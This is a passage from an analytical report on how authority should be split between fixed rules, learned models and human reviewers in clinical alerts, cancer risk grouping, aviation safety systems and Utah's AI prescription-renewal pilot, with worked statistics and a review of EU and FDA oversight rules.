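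The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals to either a new alert or the usual phone call. The alert blocked the order and stated that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

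| | Near-hard stop | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered the rule | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (in the phone group, orders that would have caused one) | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 57% | 13.5% |

The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert, after adjustment for clinician type and for repeated alerts to the same clinician. The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

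The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such an obviously useful alert from the control group. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month. These checks found four patients whose treatment the alert had probably or definitely disrupted. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to stop the trial early.

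The trial counted every abandoned order as a success, including orders for drugs that the patient needed. Clinicians dropped about 111 of the 194 orders with the alert, and would have dropped about 26 at the control group's rate. The alert group therefore had about 85 additional dropped orders, some of them for the same patient, and four disrupted treatments among 52 patients. Strom and Schinnar consider it unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

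The wording of the rule may have contributed to the delays. The rule allowed an exception when a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but not when a patient urgently needed warfarin. Clinicians who ordered warfarin were told to discontinue the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a companion trial of a milder intervention, an alert against prescribing warfarin with a common class of painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert before they could continue, but it was no more effective than a standard alert that required no response.

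### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most soft stops. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite override rates of 73% for South Korea's national system in large hospitals and 62% to 95% in other countries.

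The rate depends partly on how difficult it is to continue. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged in 2024 at a specialist hospital in Shanghai:

| Alert level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
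| Reminder | nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the alert level, because the hospital did not assign levels at random and different levels may cover different problems.

At the warning level, the system sent a doctor's reason to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 prescriptions. Doctors could reject that decision by documenting a reason, and did so for 60 prescriptions, 58 of which went ahead.

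A high override rate does not show whether the overrides were mistakes. In a one-hospital test by Jeong and colleagues, the software raised 88 alerts, and pharmacists judged that 12 of the flagged prescriptions needed intervention. A clinician who dismissed all 88 alerts would have been right 86% of the time but would have missed all 12 of those prescriptions. Overrides can be mostly appropriate and still cause serious harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review, cites a study of overridden interaction alerts that recorded 22 serious adverse drug events in three months.

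The proportion of overrides that are appropriate varies between alerts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (2022) found that clinicians responded appropriately to allergy alerts more often than to other types. It also estimated that turning off four alerts and refining others would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts without a learned model.

### Models that suppress alerts

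If clinicians dismiss nine out of ten alerts, an obvious remedy is to train a model to predict which ones they will dismiss, then hide those. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that predicts doctors' responses for this purpose. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes another such study, which used about 3.5 million alerts.

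An alert-filtering model estimates the probability $\hat q(x)$ that a clinician will override alert $x$, and the software hides the alert if $\hat q(x)$ exceeds a cutoff. But clinicians may override an alert because it is irrelevant, because they are busy, or because they have stopped reading alerts of that type, and the training data don't distinguish between these reasons.

Such a filter can do worse than repeat clinicians' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 alerts look identical to the model, and 40 of them warn of a real danger. Clinicians override 950 alerts and act on 50, and because they know things about their patients that the model does not, those 50 include 30 of the dangerous ones. The model correctly predicts a 95% override rate. With a cutoff of 90%, the software hides all 1,000 alerts:

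| | Alerts shown | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 1,000 | 10 |
| With the filter | 0 | 40 |

This model would score 95% accuracy in a test against past overrides. Retraining would not reveal the problem either, because nobody can respond to a hidden alert. Lenders have the same problem when they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Little is known about how often this happens in hospitals. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI methods for improving medication alerts. The methods reduced the number of alerts, but only three studies reported both statistical performance and clinical outcomes. Hospitals used the resulting alerts in practice in only two studies, and no study tested its model at an outside institution.

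Other training data avoid some of these problems. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chazard, Boudry and colleagues, 2021) uses historical data on patients who took warfarin or related drugs. Outcomes reflect harm to patients more directly than overrides do, but they also depend on what clinicians did. If doctors closely monitor patients on a dangerous combination, few may come to harm, and the combination will look safer than it would be without monitoring.

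### Models that add or rank alerts

A learned score can also direct attention to orders that no rule covers. MedAware, a commercial system, flags prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. According to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, it raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions in one hospital study, and doctors stopped or changed 135 of the flagged prescriptions. An alert rate of 0.4% places little burden on staff, but the figures do not show how many errors the system missed.

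In 2020, Corny and colleagues combined rules with a learned model at a French hospital to decide which prescriptions pharmacists should check first. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the system caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and that 74% of the orders it selected needed one. A pharmacist who checked only the selected orders would have missed about a quarter of those that needed intervention.

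Jeong and colleagues designed a system for drugs that prevent blood clots, and it accepts more false alarms in order to miss less. It has 44 rules about individual patients, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a model trained on 75,200 prescriptions to predict whether a pharmacist would intervene. The combined score is

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a rule flags prescription } x, \\ \hat p(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

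where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's estimate. A low estimate cannot cancel a rule's alert, so errors in the model can only add unnecessary alerts or fail to add useful ones. The alerts go to pharmacists, who decide whether to contact the doctor.

At least two pharmacists reviewed every prescription in the test periods, including those without an alert, so the researchers could count missed errors:

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Share with an alert | Alerts from the model alone | Needed intervention | Missed |
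|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 18.9% | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 966 | 32.1% | 111 | 82 | 0 |
| C, September | 417 | 28.1% | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| C, December | 31 | 22.6% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Zero misses in 120 cases give a 95% upper bound of about 2.5% on the miss rate, if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Each test lasted one to five days. The results do not separate the errors that the rules caught from those that only the model caught, so the rules may have caught most of them. At hospital B, the model added many alerts, which the authors attribute to missing laboratory data.

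This model also learned from people's decisions, but pharmacists at the hospital that supplied its training data review every order, so the data include orders that no alert had flagged. The model can still learn local habits. If pharmacists there tended to overlook a certain error, the data would label it as acceptable. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recalibrating the model for each new hospital. They did not measure whether the system prevented bleeding or clots.

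### Fixed rules first, a language model for the rest

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns patients with endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, to one of four risk groups. Fixed rules make the final decision in the cases they cover. Under current guidelines, some genetic findings take precedence over the tumour's appearance. For example, a confirmed mutation in the gene POLE puts a patient in the low-risk group even if the tumour looks aggressive. A model trained for average accuracy can misclassify these patients, because they are rare and a tumour that looks aggressive usually means high risk.

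The paper writes the decision as

$$D(x) = G(P(x), \mathcal{R}),$$

where $x$ is the patient's data, $P$ extracts the findings, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rules, and $G$ applies the rules to the findings. The system works in four steps:

1. Three specialist programs report on the tissue images, the molecular data and the clinical record. The molecular program reads DNA test results if they are available. Otherwise, a learned model infers the tumour's subtype from RNA, which reflects gene activity.
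2. The software compares these reports with 12 ranked rules from the guidelines. If any of the rules designated as hard matches, the highest-ranking match determines the risk group.
3. If no hard rule matches, the software looks up the patient's findings in the guideline's table. When confidence in the result is low, a language model considers the case using relevant guideline passages.
4. A validator recalculates the risk group that the rules require and corrects any contradiction.

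The main test used records of 541 patients from a public research collection. Hard rules decided 279 cases, and the other 262 went to the third step. The table compares EndoGov with several alternatives. The last column shows the share of patients assigned to the wrong risk group, among the 224 for whom a high-priority rule should have decided the group.

| System | Accuracy | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
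| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
| Fixed rules alone | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Fixed rules and logistic regression | 88.4% | 0% |
| Best neural network | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.9% |

Replacing the language model changed EndoGov's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points but left the violations unchanged. Dai and colleagues also added false evidence of an aggressive tumour to the records of all 48 patients with a POLE mutation, and no patient's risk group changed. One would expect both results if neither the language model nor the tissue images can override the hard rules. The two remaining violations came from fixed code that misapplied an exception.

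The top score alone gives too favourable a picture of the language models. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, was more accurate than two of the three language models when combined with the same rules, and it produced no violations.

The rules can act only on what the specialist programs report. In an audit of 212 patients with decisive genetic findings, the system missed the finding in 11, though six of these patients still received the correct risk group. Elsewhere, the paper reports that DNA data identified every patient with these findings, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. Accuracy was 98.6% when DNA results were available and 85.2% when the system had to rely on RNA.

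This weakness was more serious in a second collection of 95 patients, where overall accuracy fell to 84.2%. The hard rules were right in all 17 cases they decided, but the system correctly classified only 5 of the 20 patients with abnormal p53, which normally means high risk. For the other 15, the molecular program had reported a different subtype, so the p53 rule never applied. Fourteen of the system's 15 errors put a high-risk patient in a lower group. A learned component determined whether the rule applied, which is one way an estimate can override a constraint.

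The reference answers for the second collection came from the same guidelines as the rules, so they can be used to measure agreement with the guidelines but not whether the guidelines are right. In the first collection, the death rate roughly doubled with each step up in predicted risk, which suggests that the risk groups are medically meaningful. One researcher translated the guidelines into rules and another checked them, but no panel of specialists has yet validated the rules. The study used existing records, so it does not show how the system would affect treatment.

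### Which part should yield

A rule should override a learned score when the guideline settles the case and a direct measurement establishes the relevant fact, as when a DNA test confirms a POLE mutation. The tumour's appearance is useful evidence for other patients, but in this case the guideline already covers it, and a model that weighs it again can only introduce errors.

Many interaction alerts do not meet this standard, because they identify a possible problem without settling what to do. When clinicians dismiss nearly all alerts of one type, the hospital should first try to improve the rule. Rewriting a rule can have a large effect. In Shanghai, pharmacists revised the dose limits of a nasal spray for children, and the number of prescriptions flagged for its dosage rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason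 did not go through. Staff can also read and dispute a revised rule, unlike a learned filter.

A hospital can reasonably use a learned score to rank the alerts that remain, since pharmacists with time can still read the low-ranked ones. Hiding alerts requires stronger evidence. The hospital would need to train the model on independently reviewed cases and keep showing a random sample of the alerts it would hide, so that staff could count the dangerous ones. If the model would hide 10,000 alerts a year, a 5% sample would add 500 alerts. If none of those were dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous share would be about 0.6%, or about 60 of the 10,000. That risk may be acceptable for minor side effects but not for fatal bleeding.

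A person should be able to override a rule when withholding treatment can cause harm and the reason for an exception may not be in the record. The Pennsylvania trial shows that the override has to be quick and cover both drugs. But an override that is granted automatically when the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds provides little protection if the pharmacist is busy with another patient.

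When the facts are uncertain, both the rule and the score may be too unreliable to decide a case. A DNA test that finds no abnormal p53 is a good reason for EndoGov not to apply the high-risk rule. But if the subtype was only inferred from RNA, the rule may not have been applied because the inference was wrong. Dai and colleagues simulated a policy for the second collection that released only the results of hard rules and referred all other patients to a clinician. The policy referred 82% of all cases, including all 15 errors.

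## Advice, veto and authorisation

Under the simulated referral policy, EndoGov could release some results by itself but not others. More generally, a system's output can have five roles, which differ most clearly in what happens when nobody responds:

| Role | What the output does | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | describes the situation | nothing follows | a display shows a crash risk of 4% |
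| Recommendation | proposes an action | the action does not happen | the display suggests turning back |
| Default | starts an action unless someone stops it in time | the action happens | the drone turns back after ten seconds |
| Veto | stops an action but cannot approve one | the action stays blocked | a shield refuses a move |
| Authorisation | is enough for the action to go ahead | the action happens | the drone takes off because its estimated risk is low |

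Information and recommendations are advisory because a person has to decide before anything happens. A default takes effect unless someone objects in time, so it can be stopped only if someone is present and free to review it. By this definition, the 30-second pharmacist review in Shanghai was a default, even though it looked like an approval.

One component can have several roles. A shield that blocks moves has a veto, and if it also executes a fallback, it has authority over that fallback too.

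### Why an all-clear needs more evidence than a veto

Suppose a program sorts 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 are abnormal. It marks 99% of the abnormal images as suspicious, but also half of the normal ones. It therefore clears 4,020 images, 20 of them abnormal. (These figures are invented.)

A hospital could give this program a veto. Radiologists still read every image, but if the program flags one as suspicious, a "normal" report cannot go out until a second radiologist has read it. The program's false alarms then lead to up to 4,000 extra readings, and radiologists still read the 20 abnormal images it misses, as they would without it. Alternatively, the hospital could let the program, which is just as accurate in this design, report the 4,020 cleared images as normal without a radiologist. This saves a lot of work, but 20 patients with an abnormal image receive an all-clear, including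 any whom a radiologist would have caught.

The two designs also need different data for evaluation. To judge the veto, the hospital can study the blocked reports, which a second radiologist reads anyway. To judge the all-clears, it must pay radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared images, which nobody would otherwise read. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the cleared images are abnormal, they would have to find no errors in a sample of about 3,000.

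The acceptable risk depends on what each error costs. Let $B$ be the benefit of an action if it is harmless, $L$ the loss if it is harmful, and $p$ the probability of harm. Approving the action is better than blocking it if

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the risk must be below 1% to justify approval. If the two are equal, the risk only has to be below 50%, and a wrong veto does as much harm as a wrong approval. A veto in medicine can do serious harm, as when the Pennsylvania drug alert delayed treatments that patients needed.

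Vetoes and approvals also combine differently. Suppose two programs each wrongly clear 1% of dangerous cases, and their errors are independent. If both have a veto, 0.01% of dangerous cases get through. If approval from either is enough, about 2% do. Adding a program with a veto can never let more dangerous cases through, but adding one that can approve cases on its own can.

### Optional recommendations with seconds for review

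Suppose a program in a power grid's control room recommends disconnecting a line and gives the operator eight seconds to accept or decline, but checking the recommendation properly takes two minutes. The program formally only advises, because nothing happens without the operator's click, but the operator doesn't have time to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If operators nearly always accept, the program in effect authorises the action.

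Engineers can test for this by inserting wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many the operators reject. If a share $e$ of recommendations is wrong and operators catch a share $c$ of those, wrong actions go ahead in a share

$$e\,(1-c)$$

of cases. With $e = 2\%$ and $c = 90\%$, this is 0.2%. With $c = 0$ it is 2%, the same as if the program acted alone. How often people catch such errors in practice is a separate empirical matter, but the formula shows why the approval button alone does not settle an output's role. The operator also needs time, independent information and permission to refuse. By this measure, a default with a day's notice to an attentive expert can leave people with more control than an approval that takes eight seconds.

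Refusing a recommendation can also be too dangerous to be a real option. If the line will catch fire unless someone disconnects it, an operator who cannot check the recommendation has good reason to accept it. The designers should then test the program as they would test one that authorises actions, because its errors will have the same effect.

### Scales of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known scale of automation levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. A collision-warning system, for example, can gather and analyse information automatically while leaving the pilot to choose and carry out the manoeuvre.

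For decisions, they use a scale with ten levels, which correspond to the roles as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help | none |
| 2–4 | offers all options, a few, or one | recommendation |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves | recommendation |
| 6 | gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | default |
| 7–9 | acts, then informs the person always, on request, or if it decides to | authorisation |
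| 10 | acts and ignores the person | authorisation |

The scale does not specify how much time the person has at levels 5 and 6, so the operator with eight seconds and a committee that deliberates for a week are both at level 5. It also has no level for a machine that can only block actions, because it describes how much of a decision the machine takes over from a person.

The 2024 concept paper of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how work and authority are divided between people and the system. Level 1 is assistance, either with information (1A) or with decisions (1B). Level 2 is teamwork, in which the system carries out tasks for a person who directs it (2A) or works with the person towards a shared goal (2B). At level 3, the system decides and acts by itself, and a person can override it (3A) or cannot (3B). These levels do not measure risk, since an assistant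 that gives bad advice in an emergency can do more harm than a fully automatic system with a trivial task.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system safely. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

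For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action. A system can therefore authorise actions if someone can override it in time. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

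In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which medical software counts as a device and so falls under its oversight. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. The first rules out software that analyses medical images or certain signals, so a program that reads X-rays is always a device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by a law firm, gives the other three:

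- The software displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the intent is not that the professional "rely primarily on any such recommendations".

The last criterion is relevant to the operator with eight seconds. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. An article in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA now discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion,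 under the same criterion.

The FDA's guidance does not define "time-critical", but the term evidently covers periods much longer than a few seconds. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of the guidance's examples, software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA treats such software as a device, which manufacturers may still sell under the agency's oversight.

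Under both laws, how a "recommendation" is treated depends on what a person can do with it, not on the label. However, the FDA's criterion concerns what the software is intended for and what it makes possible, so software can meet it even if busy doctors accept every suggestion without reading the reasons.

### Acting within verified limits

Engineers can sometimes let an unreliable component act without approval by first limiting the damage it can do. Lui Sha described a standard design for this, the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), an unverified component controls the system until the system approaches the edge of its safe region, and a decision module then hands control to a simpler, verified fallback. *Runtime assurance* is the use of such checks during operation, for example in aircraft and spacecraft.

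The guarantee depends on switching to the verified controller early enough. Let $R$ be a set of safe states from which the verified controller can always keep the system safe. The decision module checks the system every $T$ seconds. It leaves the unverified controller in charge only if the system will stay in $R$ through the next check, whatever that controller does. The verified controller can then still keep the system safe if it takes over at that check.

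For a drone that flies towards a wall at speed $v$, suppose the verified controller brakes at $a$ and the learned controller can accelerate by at most $b$. The learned controller may continue only if the distance to the wall is greater than

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2 + \frac{(v+bT)^2}{2a}.$$

The first two terms are the furthest the drone can travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could then have. At 10 metres per second, with $a = 5$, $b = 2$ and ten checks a second, the limit is about 11.4 metres. With one check a second, it is 25.4 metres, so slower checking restricts the learned controller more.

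The learned controller authorises its own actions within these limits. The safety guarantee does not depend on the controller's accuracy, but it fails if wet rotors weaken the brakes or a camera overestimates the distance.

Grosvenor and colleagues apply this division of authority to engineering software in a system called GURU. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and a validated physics program makes the final check. People approve consequential actions and can override the system. They argue that a model's own confidence cannot replace the independent check, because that confidence shares the model's blind spots. The argument is sound, but the paper was written by the company that built GURU, and its main results concern usefulness. For example, in 100 cases, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. This figure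 does not measure how often the veto would stop a dangerous action.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system uses the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain. When the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the software flies it and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

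The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has to act without waiting for a response, because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the software pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The system waits until almost the last moment so that it rarely interrupts deliberate low flying. It is authorised to perform only one manoeuvre, which lasts a few seconds. Its guarantee against hitting the ground depends on an accurate map and position, and does not extend to collisions with other aircraft.

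Airborne collision avoidance software has less formal authority. ACAS X, the successor to the system on most airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and computed the expected cost of each instruction in advance. In flight, the system estimates the current state and selects the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

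ACAS X assigns a very high penalty to a collision and lower penalties to unnecessary alerts and reversed instructions. Like the reward penalties described earlier, these let the system weigh risks against each other instead of forbidding every action that could lead to a collision. An absolute rule would be hard to use here because pilots would learn to distrust a system that alerted them to every conceivable danger.

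The pilot normally carries out the instruction and has about five seconds to begin. International rules require pilots to follow it even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The collision over Überlingen in 2002 shows why. An older avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, the second followed the system, and 71 people died. The system's instructions protect both aircraft only if both crews obey, so a pilot who treats them as optional also endangers the other aircraft. ACAS X is formally advisory, but its designers have to meet the standard of evidence for a system that makes the decision itself.

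### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only drugs on a list of about 190. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a routine renewal can still involve a dangerous drug.

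The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and checks a national prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses, then applies clinical guidelines. It refers complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

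The drug list is a fixed limit, but decisions within it depend on what patients report and how the model interprets their reports. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the model can apply the correct guideline to incomplete information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to the patient's existing health record.

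The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Role of the AI's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 250 | every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | recommendation |
| 2 | next 1,000 | every decision, afterwards | authorisation |
| 3 | all later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month | authorisation |

The most important change comes between the first two phases. Physicians review every decision in both, but their review comes later in the second phase. It can still uncover an error and lead to a warning, though the patient may already have taken the drug. In every phase, patients can ask for a physician and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. The pharmacists' power is the closest to a veto because they can use it before handing over the drug. The state and the company can each end the agreement at any time.

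In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every decision, and noted that the board has an advisory role. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review and accountability". This objection concerns the later phases, so the safety of the first phase does not answer it.

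After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which also gives results for the first five months. Converted to 1,000 requests, they are:

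| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, finding the referral too cautious |

The 65 cases matter most for the second phase, when the pharmacy would receive those renewals before a physician had asked for more information. Most may have been harmless, since a second physician usually considered the AI's information sufficient. In about 22 cases, neither physician did. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

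The 87 unnecessary referrals took up time, but the state is in no hurry to reduce them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's comment that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would turn some referrals into renewals, so the current agreement rate would no longer apply.

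The first phase is also too small to show that harm is rare. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of 250 patients, physicians see 180 such recommendations. Even if none were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share would be about 1.7%. The agreement lists approval and concordance rates among its benchmarks but does not set a passing score for them.

Responsibility becomes less clear as review declines. The agreement allows a clinician to be the named prescriber without contacting the patient, and the state will not discipline the clinician for that alone. Injured patients can still sue. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, finds the agreement unclear about how far Doctronic is accountable for injuries. She also warns that companies may significantly change such tools after adoption without comparable scrutiny.

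Utah has since extended the approach to new prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an app by Nolla Health that scores acne from photographs of the face and selects a treatment. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can start a treatment, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it can only choose from eight creams, gels or similar products. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees these reviews.

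To advance to the next phase, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and must never miss a patient whom it should have stopped or referred because the drug was unsuitable. These criteria rightly allow some disagreement about treatment but do not allow wrongly clearing a patient. However, only patients for whom the drug is unsuitable provide evidence on the second criterion. If the first 100 patients included ten of them, the AI could catch all ten and still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

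## The argument for keeping uncertain outputs advisory

In Utah's pilots, an AI system gains the power to authorise prescriptions after physicians have reviewed its decisions for the first 100 or 250 patients. The argument for keeping a system in an advisory role for longer has five premises:

1. The bound on the system's errors may not hold for the case at hand.
2. An error would be grave and hard to reverse.
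3. A person has relevant knowledge that the system lacks.
4. That person will judge independently and in time.
5. The delay is tolerable.

The conclusion is that the system should advise and a person should decide.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons not to let the system act alone. Premises 3 to 5 are reasons to expect that involving a person will help. If a hospital finds that its reviewers approve everything they see, premise 4 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. But that doesn't make the system any safer, so the hospital has to improve the review, limit the system to cases with better evidence, or do without it.

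### What an interval can justify

Under the approval rule derived earlier, the probability of harm must be below $B/(B+L)$, which is 1% for a benefit $B$ of 1 and a loss $L$ of 99. Approving an action with a probability of harm $p$ then yields $1 - 100p$ on average, and blocking it yields nothing. An interval for $p$ can lie below the limit, above it, or on both sides:

| Interval for the probability of harm | Average result of approving | What the interval supports |
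|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.4% | a gain of 0.6 to 0.9 | approval by the system, if the interval's assumptions hold |
| 0.3% to 4% | between a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 3 | a person's decision or more data, and blocking until then |
| 2% to 6% | a loss of 1 to 5 | blocking, unless a person knows of a reason for an exception |

The width of the middle interval matters when someone can learn more about a case before deciding. If nobody can, only the average probability matters. An operator who considers 0.3% and 4% equally likely has an average of 2.15%, so the system should block the action. But suppose the two figures belong to two equally common kinds of patient whom a doctor can tell apart. Approving the action only for low-risk patients gains 0.7 of its benefit in half of all cases, or 0.35 per case. The doctor's decision is therefore worth having if obtaining it uses up less than about a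 third of the action's benefit.

For the lowest interval, 0.1% to 0.4%, a doctor would still approve after learning the exact risk within it. Review therefore adds nothing unless the doctor knows something the interval leaves out.

A narrow interval does not justify authority if its assumptions are doubtful. Suppose the interval from 0.1% to 0.4% comes from a large data set at another hospital, and there is a 5% chance that those data do not apply here. If $r$ is the probability of harm in that event, the overall probability can be as high as

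$$0.95 \cdot 0.004 + 0.05\,r,$$

which exceeds 1% once $r$ is above about 12%. More data from the other hospital would narrow the interval further but leave the 5% unchanged.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had not noticed these error rates because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how often the model is wrong across a population.

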